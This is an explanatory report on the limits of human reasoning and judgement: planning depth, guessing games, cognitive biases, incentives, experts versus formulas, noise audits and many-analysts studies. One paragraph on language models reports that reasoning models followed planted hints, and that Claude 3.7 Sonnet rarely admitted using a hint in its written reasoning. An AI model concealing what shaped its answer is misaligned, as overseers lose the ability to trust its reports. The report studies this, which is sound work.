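The two explanations are compatible. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, especially the patterns that matter for evaluating them. Someone who recognises these patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. If this is right, how far ahead a person plans depends partly on how familiar the situation is. An experienced manager may plan many steps ahead in a familiar market but very few in a new one.

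### Stopping at a loss

The four-in-a-row program drops unpromising moves, a feature based on earlier experiments in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012). In these experiments, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed number of points. The volunteers learned the layout and then had to earn as many points as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight. Eight moves allow 256 possible sequences.

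Some moves caused a large loss (140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group) but opened the way to a gain of 140 points. People in the 140-point group could always avoid the loss without lowering their total, because an equally good route went around it. But avoiding the loss could leave people in the 70-point group with a lower total, because they might give up 140 points to save 70.

Participants in all three groups tended to stop considering a sequence when they reached the large loss. The researchers estimated that 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop there than at other points. Those who faced a loss of 70 did this about as much as those who faced a loss of 140, even though stopping there cost them more. The researchers therefore consider this kind of pruning a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort.

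Ordinary dislike of losses can't fully explain the pattern. Huys and colleagues estimated that participants weighted a loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, so a loss of 70 would count as 98, which is still less than the gain of 140 that followed it. Participants also understood the trade, but stopped looking for it when they had more moves to consider. With three moves left, they often accepted the loss and collected the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

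*Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, a later paper by Huys, Lally and colleagues, found that people prune within smaller subtasks and come to reuse favourite sequences of actions. People can take these shortcuts and still earn most of the reward. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (2015), a commentary on that work, gives an example in which participants preferred a five-step route worth 60 points to the best one, worth 70. They lost a seventh of the possible reward and avoided most of the calculation. That is a good trade-off for a routine decision, but a firm that chooses a market once in ten years might prefer to do the calculation.

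People are more flexible about how much they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that participants appeared to plan further ahead on some problems than on others. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online chess games, which found that players spent more time on positions where extra calculation was more useful, and that stronger players did this more. People also save effort by ignoring unlikely outcomes, which works well unless one of those outcomes would be disastrous. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, participants steered a spaceship between planets using some moves with uncertain results, and they tended to leave the improbable results out of their plans. Older adults planned less far ahead than young adults but ignored unlikely outcomes to about the same degree.

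### Guessing what others will guess

These planning tasks are hard because there are many possible sequences. Strategic games are also hard because players have to account for the other players' reasoning. Economists often study this with a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Players who take no steps of reasoning pick at random, so their numbers would average about 50. A player who takes one or more steps assumes that everyone else takes one fewer.

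| Steps of reasoning | Average expected from the others | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 |

After ten steps the best guess is below 1, and 0 is the only number that is still a best guess when everyone else picks it too. If all the players were perfect reasoners and knew this about each other, they would all pick 0.

In practice, hardly anyone chooses 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with several groups of students. When the target was two thirds of the average, first guesses averaged about 37, and many were close to 33 or 22, the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning would produce. When the same groups played again, their guesses moved towards 0. Seeing what others did had some of the same effect as reasoning more steps ahead.

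Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, used many different games to estimate how many steps of reasoning people take. Their model assumes that the number of steps varies between people according to a Poisson distribution, which is determined by its average alone. An average of 1.5 steps fitted many of the games, which would mean that about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take three or more.

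The model is also a little more realistic than the table, because its two-step players know that some people take no steps and others take one. In the number game, with an average of 1.5 steps, a two-step player would expect 40% of the other players to take no steps and 60% to take one, giving an average guess of 40. The best reply is therefore 27, not 22.

A guess that reflects only a few steps of reasoning does not necessarily mean that the player is unable to reason further. If a whole group behaved as the model predicts, its average guess would be about 33 and the winning number about 22. A player who had worked out that perfect reasoners choose 0, but who also knew how people really play, would pick 22 and win. Someone who had stopped after two steps could make the same guess. So the game measures a combination of how far people reason and how far they expect others to reason. Similarly,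 working out what perfectly rational rivals would do is of little use to the bicycle firm if its actual rivals set prices out of habit.

### Looking at what people look at

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues separated these explanations in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002) by recording what information people used. Two players had up to three rounds to divide a sum of money. The first player proposed how to split $5. If the second player refused, the sum shrank to $2.50 and the second player proposed a split. If the first player refused that, the sum shrank to $1.25 and the first player made a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing.

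A player can solve this game by working backward from the last round. In that round the first player could keep nearly all of the $1.25, because the second player would get nothing by refusing. So in the middle round the second player has to offer about $1.25 of the $2.50, and would keep the rest. In the opening round, then, the first player needs to offer only about $1.25 of the $5.

The average offer was $2.11. Players may have been generous, or feared that an opponent would reject an unfair offer out of anger. To test this, the researchers had some participants play against a computer, which they knew would play perfectly and had no feelings to offend. Their offers fell only to $1.84. After the researchers taught participants to reason backwards from the last round, offers to the computer fell to $1.22. So 27 cents of the original 86-cent excess disappeared when a computer replaced the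 human opponent, and the rest disappeared after the lesson.

Participants had to open boxes on the screen with the mouse to see the amounts for each round. Those who had not had the lesson did not look at the boxes in the order, or for the length of time, that reasoning backwards would require. This is stronger evidence of limited reasoning than the offers alone, since nobody can take account of a later round without looking at what it is worth. But the limit was easy to remove, because the participants were capable of the reasoning and most simply hadn't thought to start at the end. An organisation that trains its analysts to start there, or includes that step in a checklist, may do much better than untrained people in an experiment.

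### Beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists also test higher-order reasoning with stories. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others think, feel and want. In a well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. A second-order question might be where Anne thinks Sally will look, and each further order adds one more mental state to track. For the bicycle firm, a third-order question would be what the firm thinks its rival believes the firm intends to do.

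*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models with adults on a new set of handwritten questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near the adult level overall, and GPT-4 did better than the adults on sixth-order questions. People without notes would probably struggle to keep track of six layers of mental states. A language model can refer back to every word of the story while it answers, which may partly explain its advantage.

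Other comparisons were less favourable to the models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites one study in which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, and another in which it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. The results probably differ partly because of the choice of questions, since versions of the classic stories are all over the internet and a model may have learned the answers.

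The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by changing small details of the story. In one variation, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside and has no false belief. Models often gave the answer to the original story anyway, so they seemed to be repeating memorised text instead of reasoning. But *Understanding Large Language Models* also cites later work in which many of the errors disappeared when the question spelled out what the change implied, such as that people can see through a transparent box. In those cases, the models could track the character's belief but had missed a fact about the physical world.

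Much stronger reasoning models have replaced GPT-4 since its release in 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models handle nested beliefs. They are also no reason to expect that people would still do better.

Even a perfect score would not show that a person or an AI can do much of what strategic analysis requires. The stories contain everything the reader needs to know about who saw what, but the bicycle firm has to guess what its rivals have seen and work those guesses into a plan for several years. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question how people use theory of mind while thinking many steps ahead, so there is no good measurement yet of how well people do it.

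## Experiments on the shortcuts people use in place of full analysis

A manager judging how likely the bicycle firm is to succeed abroad may instead answer an easier question, such as how good its bicycles are. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. Kahneman's *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* links it to how readily thoughts come to mind. The manager has an opinion of the bicycles at once but would have to work to estimate the firm's chance of success. The manager may not notice that the question has changed.

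Most of the classic problems relate only two or three variables, and people can hold about four in mind at once. Something other than limited capacity must therefore explain why people get these problems wrong.

### Judging probability by resemblance

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

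Linda must be at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But 85% of the students chose "feminist bank teller" as more probable. They seem to have judged how well each statement matched the description of Linda. Another group ranked a longer list of statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their ranking was almost identical to the one that people gave for probability. When the researchers left out the description, almost nobody made this mistake.

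Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first statement to plainly include both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group chose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, even though that bet could win only if the other did too. These rates are well below the original 85%, so wording probably explains some of the errors, but it can't easily explain the rest.

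Expertise did little to prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. In 91% of cases, the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Doctoral students in decision science did about as badly as beginners when the two statements about Linda were part of a list of eight. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated only the two statements, 36% made the mistake.

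The researchers also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off, and gave it 0.47%. The invasion made the forecast more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, although adding an event can only make a forecast less likely to come true. A business plan that explains in detail how rivals will respond may seem more credible for the same reason.

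Tversky and Kahneman note that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the 85% figure does not indicate how often people misjudge probabilities in ordinary work.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a rule-testing task. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave a version of it to university students in Nairobi. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Each has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and a friend claims that every card with an even number is green on the back. Which cards should you turn over to find out whether this is true?

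The answer is the 8 and the brown card, because only a card that is both even and brown would break the rule. Only 14% of answers were correct. A common mistake is to turn over the green card, which cannot break the rule whatever number is on its other side. People seem to look for cards the rule mentions instead of cards that could prove it false.

An analyst can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a consultant claims that every firm that entered a new market at a low price succeeded. To test this, the analyst should look at firms that entered at a low price and at firms that failed. Studying more successful firms cannot refute the claim.

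The students did much better when Enke and colleagues set the same logic problem in a bar. The students had to enforce a minimum drinking age of 18, and the cards showed beer, soda, 16 years old and 25 years old. The solution is to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, and 57% of answers were correct. Many people who fail the abstract version can therefore do the reasoning in a familiar setting.

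The cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, contains questions with an obvious answer that is wrong. Enke and colleagues adapted two of them. In the first, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. The ball costs 5. In the second, five nurses take five minutes to measure the blood pressure of five patients, and participants must work out how long ten nurses would take with ten patients. The answer is five minutes, because each nurse needs five minutes per patient.

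Only 39% of answers were correct, and about half were 10, the tempting wrong answer. Scores vary greatly between groups. Enke and colleagues report that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) averaged 73% correct on Frederick's original three questions, compared with 48% at Harvard and 19% at the University of Toledo. The overall result has replicated well. In an analysis combining 118 studies and almost 45,000 people, 36% of answers to the two questions were correct, close to the 34% that the Nairobi students achieved without pay.

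### Reading a total from its inflows and outflows

People also misjudge how quantities build up over time. A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as money in an account, and its flows are what goes in and out. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store during each of 30 minutes. They asked when the most and the fewest people were in the store.

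Both the fullest and the emptiest moments can be found from the graph without calculation. More people entered than left until minute 13, then the reverse, so the store was fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end, because the later net loss was clearly larger than the earlier net gain. All of the students had taken calculus, and about 95% could read from the graph when the most people entered and when the most left. But only 44% found when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for the fullest moment was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the largest margin.

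Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Suppose the bicycle firm's warehouse receives 500 bicycles a month and ships 300. If the firm cuts deliveries to 400, the warehouse will still gain 100 bicycles a month, but a manager using this heuristic would expect the stock to fall. People make the same mistake about climate change when they think a fall in carbon dioxide emissions will stop the gas from building up. Carbon dioxide will keep accumulating until emissions fall to the rate at which natural processes remove it.

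The researchers tried several ways to make the task easier. Using 12 minutes of data instead of 30 made no significant difference, and neither did changing the store to a bathtub. In an especially simple exercise, 37 undergraduates saw that ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left. They had to write down the number of people inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got it wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

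*Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same failure among 400 participants, but researchers disagree about the cause. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that how experimenters present the problem may hide what people understand. Format may matter somewhat, since 69% of the students who saw a bar chart found the peak, compared with 52% of those who saw a line graph, although this difference could be chance. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 47% found the peak when Cronin and colleagues gave them the numbers in sentences instead of a graph. A spreadsheet would find the peak immediately, but only if the user knew to add up the differences.

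### How form and content affect logic

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about groups. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, combined six sets of results in which participants saw all 64 possible pairs of premises and wrote down what followed, if anything. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 90% across the 27 pairs that have a valid conclusion.

An easy pair of premises is "all the beekeepers are artists" and "some of the chemists are beekeepers", from which nearly everyone concludes that some of the chemists are artists. The hardest pair has the same first premise, but the second is "none of the chemists is a beekeeper". All that follows is that some of the artists (the beekeepers) are not chemists, and only 1% of answers were correct. Most people conclude that none of the chemists is an artist, but the chemists might all be artists who don't keep bees.

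People also draw conclusions when nothing follows from the premises. Suppose all the bicycle firm's customers are cyclists and some cyclists are wealthy. It doesn't follow that some of the customers are wealthy, because the wealthy cyclists might all buy from other firms. With premises of this form, people made this mistake in 70% of answers and correctly said that nothing followed in only 16%.

The order of difficulty was similar across the six sets of results, which came from Italy and the United States, so the finding is robust. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird counted 12 theories that try to explain it and considered none adequate. One of the more successful holds that people imagine a situation that fits the premises and draw a conclusion from it, often without looking for another situation that would refute the conclusion. Individuals also differ widely. In two groups of 20 students, the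 best drew 85% of the valid conclusions and the worst drew 15%. A single error rate for human logical reasoning would therefore mean very little unless we knew which arguments and people it covered.

How people judge an argument depends on its content as well as its form. If we replace beekeepers, artists and chemists with bicycles, vehicles and vans, the premises of the hardest problem become "all bicycles are vehicles" and "no van is a bicycle". Nobody would conclude that no van is a vehicle. Knowledge of the world helps people reject this argument, but it can also make a bad argument look sound. For example, "all bicycles have wheels and all tandems have wheels, so all tandems are bicycles" looks sound because the conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that all wheelbarrows are bicycles.

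This tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is is called belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 8% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the rates were 92% and 46%.

Believable conclusions mostly seem to make people readier to accept any argument, good or bad, without making them generally worse at telling the two apart. This finding, from 22 studies with almost 1,000 participants, casts doubt on psychologists' long-held view that people reason better about conclusions they find hard to believe. In a firm, this would mean that the board accepts a forecast too easily when it matches what they already think, and is less likely to accept a sound but surprising one.

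### Whether money and effort remove the errors

Participants in an experiment have little reason to think hard, while a firm choosing a market may have millions at stake. To find out whether the size of the stakes matters, Enke and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. Some could earn an ordinary bonus of 130 shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer. Others could earn 100 times as much, more than their typical monthly income. The students did the card task, the cognitive reflection test, a problem about medical screening, or questions testing whether an irrelevant number influenced their estimates.

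The large bonus made the students spend about 40% longer on the questions, but it hardly improved their answers. Enke and colleagues used two versions of the card and screening problems, making six tasks in all. In five of the six, accuracy did not differ significantly between the large bonus and the ordinary one. Only scores on the cognitive reflection test clearly rose, and the increase was small. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The study can't rule out small benefits, but 68 economists and students who predicted the results had expected performance to improve by about 25%.

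Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with a dice game. With a real $25 at stake, 65% of students chose a bet that was necessarily less likely to pay than another they were offered. When the money was imaginary, 62% did.

Cronin and colleagues offered time instead of money, telling 32 undergraduates that they could leave as soon as they answered the department store questions correctly but otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, only 16% found when the store was fullest, about the same as students without the incentive. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again as often as they liked. Students who eventually answered both hard questions correctly needed 4.6 attempts on average, and some other students were still wrong when the hour ended.

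Effort probably helps most when people already know a method that works. Anyone who pauses over the bat and ball problem can add up the prices and see that 10 is wrong, but someone who doesn't understand accumulation can study the graph for an hour and still not find the answer. In the bargaining experiment, a short lesson in reasoning backwards removed an error that people had not corrected on their own. A firm that wants better analysis may get more from teaching its staff a method than from offering a bigger bonus.

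All these participants worked alone on unfamiliar problems. A real analyst with a month's pay at stake would probably ask a colleague or look up how to do the calculation.

### When shortcuts work well

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many of these errors result from the way experimenters present the problems. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes a 1996 dispute over whether the errors disappear when a problem gives counts of cases instead of probabilities. Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but not to the attempt to discredit the earlier findings.

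The screening problem that Enke and colleagues used shows why using counts instead of percentages might help. In the problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. When asked how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer, most people give a number that is much too high. Among 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So only eight of the roughly 103 women with positive tests have cancer, or about 8%.

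In the Nairobi experiment, students got 11% of problems like this roughly right when they saw percentages, and 26% when they saw counts with a diagram. Counts helped, perhaps together with the diagram, but about three quarters of the answers were still wrong. The benefit can be larger for simpler problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because the first group includes everyone in it. When the students were instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%. It fell to 11% when they were also asked how many of the men were over 55.

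Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules can beat complicated ones. To predict which of two countries will buy more electric bicycles, an analyst using a rule called take-the-best would compare them on the most reliable clue, such as current bicycle sales, and consider other clues only if the countries were equal on it. In 1999 Gigerenzer's group compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. On the cases used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%.

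Regression lost its lead because some of the patterns it had fitted were coincidences that did not recur. This is a danger mainly when data are scarce, as they often are for a firm entering its first foreign market. But the result does not justify shortcuts in general. Ignoring a weak clue about a country reduces accuracy only slightly, whereas someone who ignores how bicycles accumulate in a warehouse will get the wrong answer every time deliveries exceed sales.

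Psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defended shortcuts on different grounds in 2020. On their view, which they call resource rationality, a good method strikes the best balance between the quality of its results and the time and effort it takes. One application is to anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number a person has just seen. Someone who starts from that number and adjusts it may sensibly stop when further adjustment would improve the estimate too little to justify the effort.

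This predicts that people will adjust more when they are paid more for accuracy. In the Nairobi experiment, students first saw a random number, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Their estimates followed the random number closely. Students offered the larger bonus took longer to answer, but there was no detectable difference in their accuracy. Perhaps they did not know enough astronomy for extra thought to help, in which case their shortcut may have been reasonable.

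Whether a shortcut is sensible therefore depends on the tools available. A manager without a computer might reasonably guess when the warehouse will be full, but guessing saves almost no time if a spreadsheet or an AI system can work out the answer in seconds.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

An AI system, like a second human reviewer, is a much better check on an analyst if its mistakes differ from the analyst's. If both give the same tempting but wrong answers, their agreement will make the analyst more confident without making the work more accurate.

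Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may well pick up human habits. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that several models showed belief bias on syllogisms and, like people, did better on the card task when its content was realistic. But this resemblance can shrink as models improve. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that as OpenAI's early models grew larger, they more often gave the intuitive wrong answer to questions like the bat and ball. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning.

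Those questions are as famous as the false-belief stories, so here too researchers get a better test by changing the details. For example, they can make the tempting answer correct. If the bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100, instead of 100 more than the ball, then the ball does cost 10. A model that answers 5 has given the answer to the original puzzle instead of the changed one.

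Problems without a single correct answer can reveal other biases. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Lieder compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reversed the wording of the question. A firm could test for this by asking a model whether to enter a market, and then whether to stay out of it.

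Writing out the steps should help a reasoning model with the bat-and-ball problem, since it can check the total before answering, but irrelevant information can still influence its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert thought the answer was C. Reasoning models often switched to the suggested answer, even when it was wrong. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, so a reader usually could not tell from the reasoning what had influenced the answer.

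Newer models have replaced those tested in 2025 and may have very different error rates. Either way, an analyst can easily reduce the risk of a shared mistake by asking the AI for an independent forecast before revealing the firm's own figure.

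## How accurate and consistent professional analysts are

Professionals have training, tools and time that participants in laboratory experiments usually lack. Professionals' error rate is harder to measure, because real cases rarely have a known correct answer. Researchers can wait to see how events turn out, give several professionals the same case, or plant mistakes in finished work and see who finds them.

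### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of predicting such things as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, a trained person studies the information about a case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the information, using weights calculated from earlier cases. Meehl found about 20 comparisons of how often each method was right. In all but one, the formula did at least about as well as the experts.

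In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies from medicine, psychology and other fields. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. About half of the studies found little difference. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl said the experts did better in no more than 5% of studies.

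Defenders of experts reply that people have to choose a formula's variables. Somebody had to realise that previous convictions might matter before a formula could give them a weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes accepted this, and argued in 1979 that people are good at choosing which variables matter but bad at combining them. He found that even formulas that gave every variable the same weight often predicted better than experts. This fits the laboratory finding that people can relate only about four variables at once. The bicycle firm might therefore have its analysts identify what affects sales, such as hills, rainfall and cycle paths, and use a formula to combine these factors.

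Experts can also notice exceptions. Meehl's example was a formula that correctly predicts that a certain man goes to the cinema every week. If he breaks his leg, anyone can see that he'll stay at home, but the formula has no variable for broken legs. However, real exceptions can be hard to tell from imagined ones. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. An expert who overrules it will improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, compared with its usual 20%. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a strong impression from an interview may not, since Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview material.

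Counting correct predictions is not always enough to compare doctors with diagnostic rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concludes that the two probably differ mainly in how much evidence they require before calling a result positive. A doctor who sends more patients for tests will miss fewer illnesses but raise more false alarms, so which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

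### Forecasts about politics and economics

A formula needs many past cases with known outcomes, and there have been too few trade wars to build one for them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert judgement on questions of this kind. Over about 20 years, he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for events such as a change of government. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that as a group they were barely more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

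Later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The training included advice to start from how often similar events had happened. Working in teams also improved accuracy. The best 2% of forecasters, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, mostly kept their lead in later years.

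However, most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert forecasts was close to chance for events about five years away. The bicycle firm could expect a trained forecaster to help predict next year's subsidies, but has little reason to trust anyone's prediction of what rivals will charge near the end of a ten-year lease.

### Noise audits

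A firm can measure how consistent its experts are without waiting for outcomes. In a noise audit, several people in the same job judge the same cases separately, and the auditor measures how far their answers differ. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes such audits and defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same.

Their best-known example comes from a large insurance company. In an interview reposted as *so thats noise and you find variability* (2018), Kahneman describes giving about 50 underwriters, the people who set premiums, realistic cases of financial firms that wanted insurance against fraud. Noise is measured as the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise* gives an example in which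 two underwriters quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk. The $7,200 difference is 55% of the $13,100 average.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports the same median difference in the audit. Staff who set claim payments differed by a median of 43%. In the article's survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, the median expected variation in expert judgements was 10%. Managers apparently didn't know about the problem because two underwriters rarely price the same case.

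Nobody knows the correct premium in these cases, but quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 must be wrong by a combined total of at least $7,200, or an average of at least $3,600 each. These errors don't cancel out for the company, because quotes that are too low bring in business that loses money and quotes that are too high lose customers to competitors.

Other professions have similar problems. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Sibony says in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that people also disagree with themselves when they see a problem again without recognising it, and that the outside temperature can affect judges' sentences.

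Averaging separate judgements reduces noise. If four underwriters' errors are independent, the average of their quotes will vary only half as much as a single quote. Averaging does not remove an error they all share, such as underestimating how common fraud has become. Similarly, a formula that quotes $12,000 for every firm of the same kind has no noise, but its quote may be too low every time.

### Same data, different answers

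Setting a premium is a quick judgement on a single case. Professionals also often disagree on research projects, which take weeks and involve many linked decisions. In many-analysts studies, separate teams get the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Most of the analysts had doctorates. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The teams chose which variables to adjust for, such as a player's position or league, and used 21 different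 combinations. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work each explained little of the variation in the estimates.

Brain imaging requires even more choices. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people and nine hypotheses about which brain regions would be active during gambling decisions. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, compared with 50% for an even split.

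Combining the teams' underlying brain maps produced much more agreement than their separate conclusions did. Some of the disagreement came from error, as at least four teams used a statistical model that failed to separate the brain's response to possible winnings from its general activity during the task. The researchers also ran a market in which participants could bet on the results before seeing them. Even traders who had analysed the data themselves expected about 60% of teams to report a significant result for the average hypothesis, but fewer than a third did.

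Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 1,253 usable statistical models based on the same international surveys. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions and characteristics of the teams to explain the differences, but 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

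### Whether disagreement means error

Critics argue that the teams in these studies were often answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration study combined at least two measures of immigration with six kinds of policy, including pensions, health care and housing. Immigration could easily affect support for some of these policies but not others. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it.

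The football question was also vague. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall and colleagues, 2025) reports that sociologists who reanalysed that study found four interpretations of the question. One team might ask whether dark-skinned players get more red cards. Another might ask whether a referee would treat the same tackle differently depending on the player's skin colour, which is a question about bias and needs a different analysis.

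In Kowall and colleagues' own study, analysts who looked at people at a single point in time found less heart disease among those who had never married, while analysts who followed people over time found more. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, discuss a possible reason: unmarried men may be more likely to die after a heart attack, so a study that only includes people alive at one point in time would miss those who had died. Which other variables the analysts adjusted for made little difference. Rohrer and colleagues conclude that many skilled analysts lack the ability to state exactly what they are trying to estimate and then choose a method that estimates it.

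If all the teams were answering one question with one right answer, the split of 20 to nine means that at least nine teams were wrong. But perhaps none were wrong, if they were answering four different questions. The risk is similar in both cases for a client who asked only one question and will read only one report.

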